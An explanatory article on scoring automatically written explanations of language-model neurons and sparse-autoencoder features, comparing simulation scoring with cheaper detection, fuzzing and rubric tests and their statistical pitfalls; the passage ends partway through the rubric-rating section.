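# Cheaper alternatives to simulation scoring for feature explanations, and how well they match human judgement

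## What is a feature explanation, and what does a score say about it?

A feature explanation is a short, plain-language description of what makes one unit inside a neural network respond, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers who study how language models work internally now have other language models write these explanations, often for millions of units at a time. The same model or another one then tests each explanation on other text, which produces a numerical score. In the first standard test, simulation scoring, a model predicts how strongly the unit responds to every word or piece of a word, which gets expensive quickly. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several cheaper tests. They want to know whether the scores from these tests agree with simulation scores, and whether any of the scores agree with the judgement of people who read the explanations.

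### Neurons, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. In some layers, each number is the activation of one neuron, or how strongly that neuron fires on the token.

Neurons are hard to explain. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Any short sentence that covered all four would also cover a great deal else. This problem is usually called polysemanticity. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe one suspected cause, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own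 combination of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the model's internal state for one token, a list of numbers x, and rewrites it in two steps:

- The encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). The list f is usually much longer than x, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.
- The decoder tries to rebuild the original state from f, as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

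Training pushes x̂ towards x and most entries of f to zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation on that token. The matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction in the model's internal state. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that typically under 1% of features are active on a given input. Researchers hope that a feature, unlike the neuron above, fires for one reason that a person could put into words.

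An SAE can have millions of features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on any one token. One feature fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million to explain.

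There are too many features for people to read by hand. Bricken and colleagues had a person grade features using samples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest, but the work was so slow that they stopped at 162 features and neurons. Even at an optimistic one minute per feature, one person working full time would need about a hundred years to get through 12 million features.

### From activating text to a score

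The automated procedure began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring 0.8 or more.

Work on SAE features kept the same outline. The version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) shows the steps.

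First they ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each feature fired. Passages where a feature fires are its activating examples, and the rest are its non-activating examples.

For each feature, they then showed 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each to an explainer, the model that writes the explanation. In the prompt, they marked the tokens on which the feature fired, listed their activations, and asked for one concise description of the pattern. One feature fired in passages containing "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer's description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and went on to mention returns and reversals.

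Last, a scorer, the model that tests the explanation, received that sentence and other passages, but not the true activations. The scorer's task depends on the method. In simulation, it predicts an activation for every token. In detection, it picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens fit the explanation.

The test passages need to be held out from the explainer. Otherwise it could score perfectly by listing the words in the passages it was shown. Bricken and colleagues set up their test so that the model making the predictions could learn about a feature's activations only from the explanation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate sets of articles for explaining and scoring, with about 500,000 tokens in each. The explainer sees up to ten of the strongest activating examples and five from each quarter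 of the activation range. The scorer then gets up to 50 activating examples from across that range and 50 random non-activating ones. Two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, each write explanations and test the other's.

### Too broad and too narrow

In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gave the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The example is based on a real neuron that Leo Gao found during the OpenAI project. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes that neuron as firing at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and reports that an explanation covering every use of "stop" still received a high simulation score.

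An explanation works here as a classifier because it implies whether the feature should fire on any given passage. Two quantities describe how well it classifies passages.

- **Recall** is the share of activating passages that the explanation covers.
- **Precision** is the share of covered passages on which the feature really fires.

The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers every activating passage, so its recall is perfect, but it also covers "bus stop" and "stop here", so its precision is low. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It covers only activating passages, so its precision is perfect, but it misses every "won't stop", which lowers its recall.

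In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) express the same requirement by treating an explanation as the claim that a neuron fires on "all and only" the text that fits it. The claim is false if the explanation is too broad, because the neuron doesn't fire on some of the text that fits, or too narrow, because the neuron also fires on other text.

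The Anthropic papers use different terms, because Bricken and colleagues describe the feature rather than the explanation. They call a feature specific if the concept is usually present when the feature fires, which corresponds to the explanation's recall. They call it sensitive if the feature usually fires when the concept is present, which corresponds to precision. In their Arabic-script example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, so the explanation "Arabic script" has a recall of 81%. That figure ran from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active, so recall depends a good deal on which activating examples are tested.

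Many of the alternatives to simulation scoring combine the two kinds of error into **balanced accuracy**, the average of the accuracy on activating examples and the accuracy on non-activating examples. Random guessing gives about 0.5. Plain accuracy would be misleading for EleutherAI's detection test, which used 50 activating and 20 non-activating examples per feature. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

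Suppose a test of the "stop" feature has 50 activating passages, 30 with "don't stop" and 20 with "won't stop", plus 50 non-activating ones. Suppose also that the scorer applies each explanation perfectly. The results depend heavily on where the non-activating passages come from.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision and balanced accuracy if no non-activating passage contains "stop" | Precision and balanced accuracy if all of them do |
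|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| The word "stop" (too broad) | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| "Stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.6 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.0 and 0.8 |

Random non-activating text rarely contains "stop", so the broad explanation scores as well as the correct one and better than the narrow one. Its score drops to chance when the non-activating text is harder. For this reason, the pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also includes up to 50 non-activating examples on which a feature with a similar direction fires.

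Scores on balanced test sets also don't reflect how rare features are. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their text. An explanation that covers every activating passage and only 1% of the others has a balanced accuracy of 0.995. But if the feature fires on one passage in a thousand, then in 100,000 passages the explanation covers 100 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so its precision on ordinary text is around 9%.

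Both kinds of failure occur in practice, and they depend heavily on which examples the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "buffer" and also on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The explainer described buffers as things that separate or protect when it was given only the strongest examples, and this narrow explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole activation range produced an explanation that included the other words and scored 0.95 and 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples worked better. They produced a clear explanation that scored 0.89 on both tests, while examples from the whole range produced a vague one about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above chance.

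### Scores from graded answers

Balanced accuracy needs yes-or-no answers. Some scorers return a number for each passage or token instead, and three other statistics handle those.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen activating example gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so chance is again 0.5. If two activating examples get 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-activating examples get 0.6 and 0.1, the activating example has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

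**Pearson correlation** measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If the true activations on four tokens are 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a model predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 0.89 rather than 1 because the last prediction is much too low.

**Spearman correlation** is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only the order counts. The same four predictions put the tokens in the right order, so their Spearman correlation is 1.

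Researchers also use the two correlations to compare one scoring method with another, or with human ratings, across many explanations. A Spearman correlation of 1 between two methods would mean that they rank the explanations identically, even if one gives much higher scores throughout.

### What people use a score for

Researchers use scores mainly to judge a single explanation, compare explainers or compare SAEs. Each use requires different properties of the score, so evidence that it is good enough for one use does not show that it is good enough for another.

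**Judging one explanation.** Someone who looks up a single feature wants to know whether to believe its explanation. This is probably the hardest use, since the score has to be right about that particular feature and errors cannot average out. Nobody knows the true explanation of a learned feature, so there is no correct answer to compare against. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Kim and colleagues point out, it mixes failures of the SAE with failures of the explainer. The feature may fire on text with no pattern, in which case no explanation would score well. Or it may have a clear pattern that the explainer missed, such as firing on misspellings like "freind" and "recieve" when the explainer was looking for a topic. The explainer's confidence does not help much either. Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among the explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in which GPT-4 was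 most confident.

To compare explainers, researchers keep the features, the scorer and the test passages fixed. A feature with no pattern lowers every explainer's score by about the same amount, so the comparison can still be valid even when the score of a single explanation would be misleading. OpenAI found that more capable explainers scored higher on average, but that GPT-4 still did worse than people. Paulo and colleagues later found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations scored only slightly better than Llama 3.1 70b's, and that both scored close to a human's. Researchers can also use such comparisons to tune the pipeline, for example to choose how many examples to show. But if the scorer gives higher scores to a certain kind of wording, that bias does not cancel out. EleutherAI cautions that people do not always write explanations to score well on fuzzing and detection, and that explanations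 people find good may need different measures.

To compare SAEs, researchers keep the explainer and scorer fixed and average the scores over many features of each SAE. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes this as a common way to test a new SAE against older ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the average score as one of eight metrics in a benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, but notes that this type of score often doesn't distinguish SAE designs well.

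Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested how reliable the benchmark's average is. Five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds gave a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. By Chanin's calculation, two SAEs with one run each must differ by at least 0.016 for the gap to be reliable, which is fairly good for this kind of metric. Chanin could not check the score against known right answers, because the artificial features used for that test have no meaning in words. Chanin also compared four close variants of one SAE design, each trained three times. Seven of the 34 metrics detected differences between the variants beyond training noise, but the explanation score was not one of them, so a researcher who chose the best-scoring variant from a single run would have been choosing mostly on the effect of the random seed.

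## How does simulation scoring work, and why did it become the standard?

OpenAI published simulation scoring in May 2023 as a way to test explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A simulator predicts the neuron's activations from its explanation, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Within months, other researchers applied the same test to SAE features.

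### What the simulator reads and predicts

OpenAI used GPT-4 as both the explainer and the simulator. To choose text for the explainer, OpenAI ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024).

The simulator's prompt begins with a short instruction stating that each neuron responds to some particular thing and that activations run from 0 to 10, with most at 0. A few worked examples follow, pairing explanations of other neurons with passages whose activations are filled in. The prompt ends with the explanation under test and a passage without activations.

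For each token, the simulator assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. The prediction is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. If the simulator gives the token "stop" a 60% chance of being an 8, a 30% chance of being a 10 and a 10% chance of being a 0, the prediction is 7.8. When the probability is spread widely across the scale, the prediction therefore falls near the middle instead of at the single most likely number.

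There are two ways to get these probabilities, and they differ a lot in speed.

The all-at-once read-out uses a single prompt for the whole passage. The prompt lists each token on its own line, followed by the word "unknown" where the activation would go. A language model computes probabilities for the token at every position in its prompt, even where that token is already given, so the code can look up the probability the model assigned to each number at each "unknown". One pass through the prompt gives a prediction for every token, and the simulator doesn't have to generate any text. This method requires whoever runs the model to return log-probabilities (the logarithms of these probabilities) for tokens in the prompt, not just for tokens that the model generates.

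The token-by-token read-out avoids that requirement. It sends a separate prompt for each token, showing the text up to that point and asking for a one-token answer. The code then needs log-probabilities only for the answer. But a 64-token passage takes 64 requests, each repeating the instruction and the worked examples.

OpenAI's code also has a fallback for models that don't return log-probabilities. The simulator copies out the passage and writes a whole number next to each token. If it miscopies the passage, the code sets every prediction for that passage to zero, so a good explanation can get a lower score because of a formatting error.

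In both log-probability versions, the prediction for a token depends only on that token and the text before it. The restriction is fair because GPT-2 XL also processes text from left to right, so its neurons have no access to later tokens either.

### From predictions to a score

Write a for the true activation on a token, p for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages. The score is the Pearson correlation:

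r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

As Chen notes, OpenAI's code pools the tokens, so the sums and averages run over all the test passages together.

A test of the earlier "stop" feature might use two passages of five words each, with each word counted as one token. In "please don't stop talking yet", the feature's activation is 8 on "stop" and 0 elsewhere. In "the bus stop was empty", it is 0 on every token. The explanation is "the word 'stop'", so the simulator predicts 10 for "stop" in both passages and 0 for everything else.

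The true activations average 0.8 and the predictions average 2. The numerator is 64 and the denominator is √(57.6 × 160) = 96, so the score is about 0.67. On the first passage alone, the explanation scores 1.0. The second passage can't be scored alone, because its true activations are all zero and a correlation needs variation. That is a good reason to pool the passages, since the explanation's only mistake is in the second one.

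The simulator predicted 10 when the true activation was 8, but this did not affect the score. If every prediction p becomes αp + β, with α above zero, each prediction's difference from the average is multiplied by α. This factor appears in both the top and bottom of the formula, so it cancels. OpenAI's code has a calibration step that fits a straight line from the predictions to the true activations, which leaves the score unchanged as long as the line slopes upwards. A curved transformation can change the score, even if it keeps the tokens in the same order. In the earlier example, the true activations were 1, 2, 3 and 10, and predictions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 gave a correlation of 0.89. Squaring the predictions raises it to 0.95.

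The formula has a simple approximation when a feature is either on or off, fires rarely, and gets on-or-off predictions:

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

Precision and recall here are calculated over tokens, not passages. In the "stop" example, recall is 1 and precision is 0.5, which gives 0.71. The exact value is a little lower because one token in ten isn't very rare. The correlation therefore penalises explanations that are too broad as much as ones that are too narrow, provided the test passages contain both kinds of mistake.

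### Top-and-random sampling

Random text is a poor test for a feature that rarely activates. If a feature is active in one passage in a thousand, ten random passages will contain no activation about 99% of the time. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the passages that activate the neuron most strongly with passages chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and colleagues, says the published scores used five of each.

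Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no short explanation that covers them all, but its strongest activations may still share a pattern. OpenAI wanted to know whether the method would work if researchers solved that problem. A high top-and-random score therefore supports a fairly modest claim. OpenAI reads 0.8 or more as a sign that, in GPT-4's judgement, the explanation covers most of what the neuron does on its strongest examples.

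The mix also raises the scores. Huben and colleagues considered whether combining large activations from the top passages with small ones from random text makes the task too easy. When they rescored their features on random passages only, the scores were significantly lower, but the SAE features still beat the baselines, especially in early layers. They also argue that random-only scores are too low, because a few very large activations account for much of the true correlation and a small random sample will usually miss them. Paulo and colleagues accept that oversampling the top passages introduces bias, but describe it as a way to reduce variance with little compute when scoring hundreds of examples per feature would take too much.

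I would not compare scores from two papers unless they used the same mix.

Pooling also gives a simulator credit for predicting higher activations in the top passages than in the random ones, even if it picks the wrong tokens within them. This credit can be large. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, Chen found that predicting each passage's true average activation for every token in it would outscore GPT-4's simulator.

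### Why researchers adopted it

Simulation scoring became the standard partly because it was the first established automatic test for explanations of language-model neurons. It also measures something researchers care about, which is whether an explanation helps predict activations on text the explainer hasn't seen. OpenAI released the code along with explanations and scores for every GPT-2 XL neuron, so other groups could start from a working pipeline and a large set of results.

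A single graded number also lets researchers check whether a change to the method helped. OpenAI used the score to test several changes, such as having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation in light of the neuron's activations on them. It also searched for directions in the model's internal state that would be easier to explain than single neurons. The procedure started from a random direction and wrote and simulated an explanation for it. It then adjusted the direction to raise the correlation while keeping the simulated activations fixed, and repeated the process several times. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Part of the gain must come from fitting the direction to the explanation, but a yes-or-no verdict would not have shown how to adjust the direction at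 all.

OpenAI checked the score in two ways. It first had contractors evaluate explanations, since an explainer could in principle write ones that help another model predict activations but mean little to a human reader. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. This is decent evidence that the score can be used to pick the better of two explanations, but weaker evidence about the quality of any one explanation, because both could be bad and most of OpenAI's explanations scored poorly. The simulator was also still worse than people at predicting activations, although larger simulators did better, so some low scores probably reflect the simulator rather than the explanation.

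The second check, ablation scoring, put the predicted activations back into the model. OpenAI replaced the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, it replaced the activations with the neuron's average. The score is:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D is the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original output. This divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. If the average activation shifts the output by 0.010 and the simulated activations shift it by 0.004, the ablation score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they are no better than the average. The calibration step does matter for this test, because a prediction of 10 is useless inside the model if the neuron's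 real activations are around 2.

Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard of the two, but it is expensive, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy. Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the predicted activations are accurate enough to preserve the output. The explanation would still cover only what makes the neuron fire, not what effect the neuron has when it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would score well on both tests in either case.

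SAE researchers took up the method later in 2023. Huben and colleagues used top-and-random scoring to compare SAE features with other ways of splitting up a model's internal state. Bricken and colleagues also used simulation but changed the explainer's input. According to EleutherAI, they gave it 49 examples from different parts of the activation range. Templeton and colleagues then took a similar approach with the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) extended simulation to vision models, using SigLIP, an image-and-text model, as the simulator. When Paulo and colleagues proposed their cheaper tests, they described simulation as the way researchers had measured the quality of SAE explanations until then.

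### What a high score can miss

EleutherAI's main objection is that simulation scoring is biased towards recall. The bias comes from the choice of passages, because five random ones rarely contain any text that a broad explanation wrongly covers. The correlation formula isn't the cause, since it penalises both false positives and false negatives.

In the "stop" example, if one random passage in 200 contains some other use of "stop", such as "bus stop", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains one is about 2.5%. The rest of the time, "the word 'stop'" scores exactly as well as the correct explanation. If one such passage does turn up, the explanation wrongly predicts one activation and correctly predicts five, so precision falls to 5/6 and the score is still about 0.91. Huang and colleagues make the same argument with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation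 that covers both "2000" and "2001".

Five activating passages can also be too few to reveal that an explanation is too narrow. If 60% of the feature's strong activations follow "don't" and 40% follow "won't", all five passages will show "don't" about 8% of the time, and the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" would then get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons in OpenAI's release whose explanations scored at least 0.8. To find how often a neuron failed to fire when it should, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence. To find cases where the neuron fired when it shouldn't, they searched a large corpus for text on which it fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid,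 and removed the rest.

On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. So neurons didn't activate on about a third of the text that fit their explanations, and half of the text that activated them didn't fit. For example, one neuron explained as "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, whereas random pairs of explanations and neurons scored zero. The explanations carry some information, but they are much less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests.

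The F1 scores had a correlation of only −0.1 with the simulation scores. I'd be careful with this number, because every explanation in the sample scored at least 0.8, and a correlation within such a narrow band tends to be weak even if the two measures agree well over the whole range. The test was also stricter than what OpenAI set out to measure. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while the top passages in OpenAI's test show only the strongest activations. Some of the missing recall must come from weak activations that OpenAI never said its explanations covered. The low precision is harder to excuse, because a person who reads "days of the week" will expect the neuron to fire on Thursday.

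Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a set of neurons represents the year, copying in their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. For each concept, they ranked neurons by the scores of the relevant explanations, swapped the activations of the top-ranked neurons, and counted how often the output changed as expected.

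Neurons chosen this way did about as well as randomly chosen ones on every task except numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen directly by how well their activations tracked the relevant tokens did far better on every task, so there were causal effects that the explanations missed. These results suggest that high-scoring explanations are a poor guide to which parts of a model to edit. They are weaker evidence about whether the explanations describe when neurons fire. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had a causal effect, so even a perfectly accurate explanation of one neuron would have failed this test.

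Some explanations are too vague for any test to show whether they are correct. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. The score applies to the simulator's interpretation, which may differ from a human reader's.

### Does the graded prediction matter?

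The best argument for keeping simulation, despite the expense, is that it tests how well an explanation predicts the strength of a feature's activation on each token, as well as which tokens it fires on. Most cheaper tests reduce activations to yes or no, which loses information, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* points out. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fires more weakly on similar bridges. The explanations "famous bridges" and "the Golden Gate Bridge, and to a lesser extent other famous bridges" would do equally well on a yes-or-no test, but the second should score higher under simulation.

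Paulo and colleagues doubt that this is very useful. SAE features are inactive on almost all tokens, so a predictor could capture most of the variation in a feature's activation by identifying when the feature fires and guessing its average strength each time.

How well a simulator can score by predicting only whether a feature fires depends on how much the feature's activations vary in strength. According to a formula Chen derives, perfect on-or-off predictions for a rare feature have a correlation of about 1/√(1 + κ²) with the true activations, where κ is the standard deviation of the activations when the feature fires, divided by their mean. If the feature fires with a strength of 4 half the time and 12 the other half, κ is 0.5, and a simulator that ignores the difference still scores about 0.89. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the score falls to about 0.71, and predicting the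 strengths correctly matters a good deal.

Simulation can reward graded predictions, but the usual top-and-random sampling probably removes much of this advantage. The top passages come from the upper end of the activation range, so their peaks tend to be similar. If half the nonzero activations in a test are 10 and half are 12, on-or-off predictions score above 0.99.

There is also some evidence that gains in the pooled score come largely from telling passages apart. Chen used a newer commercial model, Jev, to simulate the same 400 neurons with the same explanations and passages as GPT-4. Jev scored 0.197 on average and GPT-4 scored 0.160, but only 0.010 of the 0.037 difference came from better predictions within passages. The two models' Spearman correlations with the true activations did not differ detectably.

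Simulation scoring's use of correlation is easier to defend than its choice of passages. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran two sanity checks on 18 metrics, testing whether each detects missing or extra labels in an explanation. Pearson correlation was one of only five that passed. But no metric can penalise a false positive that isn't in the test set, so simulation with more passages, drawn from the whole activation range and including harder non-activating text, would be a better test than the version that became standard. It would also need more compute, and OpenAI already described its original procedure as "quite compute intensive".

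## How do detection, fuzzing and rubric ratings score an explanation?

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should work as a binary classifier. Someone who reads it should be able to tell whether the feature fires on a passage, but not necessarily how strongly. One reason they give is that on-or-off predictions can capture most of the variation in a feature that rarely fires. They add that simulation concentrates on text where the feature fires and so neglects the much larger amount of text where it doesn't.

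By Chen's formula, though, perfect on-or-off predictions correlate strongly with a rare feature's activations only if its nonzero activations are fairly similar in strength. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in activations that these predictions capture. For a rare feature, this is 80% if the standard deviation of its nonzero activations is half their mean, but only 20% if it is twice their mean.

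There is some evidence that activation strength carries meaning. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), judges had to find the one passage in a set that did not activate the feature. When the other passages activated it strongly, people were right 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a variant of the test, the odd passage also activated the feature, but at a different strength from the rest. Accuracy was close to chance when the two strengths were similar and higher when they were far apart, though still lower than in the first test.

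Strong and weak activations often come from visibly different text, and an explanation gets no credit for describing that difference in a yes-or-no test. But the difference between text where the feature fires and text where it doesn't was easier to see, which supports testing explanations on that difference first.

### Detection

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five unmarked passages in shuffled order. It replies with a list of five digits, 1 for each passage it predicts will activate the feature and 0 for the others.

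The prompt includes a few worked examples. One pairs an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", with five short passages and the answer 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. This answer is debatable because it counts a passage about a tackle and a guard as a match but not one about a defensive end, which is also a football position. The prompt also has an instruction to return 0 if "the tokens are mislabeled", which makes sense only for fuzzing, because detection doesn't label any tokens. Scorers seem to work despite these problems. For one SAE on Google's Gemma 2 9b, the median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for explanations assigned at random.

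Paulo and colleagues rank the activating passages by strength, split them into ten equal groups (deciles) and draw ten from each. They add 100 non-activating passages, for a total of 200 passages, or 40 prompts, per feature. The score is the balanced accuracy over all 200 passages. EleutherAI's first version drew five activating passages from each decile.

Sampling by decile matters because explanations tend to fit strong activations better than weak ones. Paulo and colleagues found that scorers recognised fewer passages from the lower deciles. The drop was steeper for explanations written from the strongest examples alone, although scorers using them were better at ruling out non-activating text. A test with only the strongest passages would measure this advantage but not the steeper drop. Across all deciles the two effects nearly cancelled out, with a median detection score of 0.72 for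 explanations written from the strongest examples and 0.74 for those written from all ten deciles.

Detection's main weakness is that it ignores which token the feature fires on. Suppose the explanation of the "stop" feature is "the word 'don't' or 'won't' when 'stop' follows it". This names the wrong token, since the feature fires on "stop", but it gets a perfect detection score because it picks out exactly the right passages.

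### Different ways to report the same answers

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection as AUROC instead of balanced accuracy. The two measures give the same number when the scorer's answers are all 0 or 1 and ties count as half. They differ only if the scorer gives graded answers, which Paulo and colleagues suggest getting from the probabilities that the scorer assigns to its answers.

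*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) reports F1, which isn't comparable with balanced accuracy. On a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, a scorer that labels every passage as activating has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.67. Unlike precision alone, F1 falls when an explanation is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that randomly removing some of the cases an explanation covers leaves its precision unchanged, because correct and incorrect cases are removed at the same rate.

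The scores also depend on the scorer model. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same explanations with Llama 3.1 8b instead of the 70b model, the median score fell from 0.74 to 0.70 on detection and from 0.76 to 0.70 on fuzzing.

### SAEBench's version of detection

Karvonen and colleagues use a much smaller detection test in SAEBench. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the steps. For each feature, the code collects three groups of passages:

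- the 12 with the strongest activations
- 7 others, drawn with probability proportional to their activation
- 10 drawn at random

The explainer receives ten passages from the first group and five from the second, with brackets around tokens whose activation exceeds 1% of the maximum. The test uses the other four activating passages and the ten random ones. The scorer, GPT-4o mini, receives all 14 together without brackets and lists the ones it predicts will activate the feature. The feature's score is the scorer's plain accuracy, and the SAE's score is the average over 1,000 features.

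Random passages rarely activate a feature, so a scorer that always answered "none" would get about 10 out of 14 passages right, or 0.71. This makes scores such as the mean of 0.839 that Chanin measured hard to interpret. If all the mistakes were on activating passages, the scorer would be finding only 44% of the activating passages, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.72. If all the mistakes were on random passages, its balanced accuracy would be 0.89.

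Four activating passages are also too few to judge a single feature. With the earlier 60–40 split between "don't" and "won't", the too-narrow explanation gets a perfect score about 13% of the time, compared with 8% for simulation's five passages. Averaging over 1,000 features removes most of this noise, but not the bias towards strong activations, which comes from how the code draws the four passages.

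### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The scorer again reads an explanation and five passages, but some tokens in each passage are now marked with double angle brackets. For each passage, it answers 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. The instructions state that all, some or none of the passages could be correct. The score is again the balanced accuracy.

In a correctly marked passage, brackets surround the tokens on which the feature fires. Some versions leave tokens with weaker activations unmarked. According to Chen, the code on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations, marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage.

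Researchers have produced the incorrect items in at least three ways:

- **Wrong marks on activating text.** EleutherAI's first version drew seven activating passages from each decile and marked five correctly and two incorrectly. For the incorrect ones, it marked random tokens on which the feature doesn't fire, using the average number of marks per passage.
- **Random marks on non-activating text.** Neuronpedia describes its fuzzing score this way, with the same proportion of tokens marked as in activating text.
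- **A mixture.** In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), half the items are correctly marked, a quarter are activating passages with wrong marks, and a quarter are non-activating passages with random marks.

These tests differ in difficulty. An activating passage with wrong marks has the right subject matter, so the scorer has to look at the marked tokens. In a random passage, usually neither the subject nor the marked tokens fit, so the scorer can answer correctly from the subject alone. EleutherAI reported that its scorer failed badly on wrongly marked activating passages, even though the marks were random, and suggested that the task might be too hard. A fuzzing score therefore means little unless the paper describes how the incorrect items were made. Chen also found that the marks can reveal the answer.

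Fuzzing catches the explanation that named "don't" or "won't" instead of "stop". The scorer rejects every activating passage because the marked word, "stop", doesn't fit the explanation. It also rejects nearly all the incorrect items, so the balanced accuracy is about 0.5, compared with 1.0 on detection.

But fuzzing can miss errors about context. Suppose a feature fires on "the" only in legal documents, and the explanation is "the word 'the'". The scorer accepts every correctly marked passage and rejects almost every passage with random marks, so the fuzzing score is close to 1.0. In detection, the scorer would label nearly every passage as activating, because most English passages contain "the", so the score would be close to 0.5. Paulo and colleagues make the same point about common tokens and recommend using both tests.

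### Rubric ratings

A rubric rating replaces the yes-or-no answer with a grade. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, an explanation and a passage with the activating text highlighted. It rated the fit on a four-point scale:

- **0:** the explanation is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- **1:** it relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text.
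- **2:** it relates loosely to the highlighted text, or to the context near it.
- **3:** it cleanly identifies the activating text.

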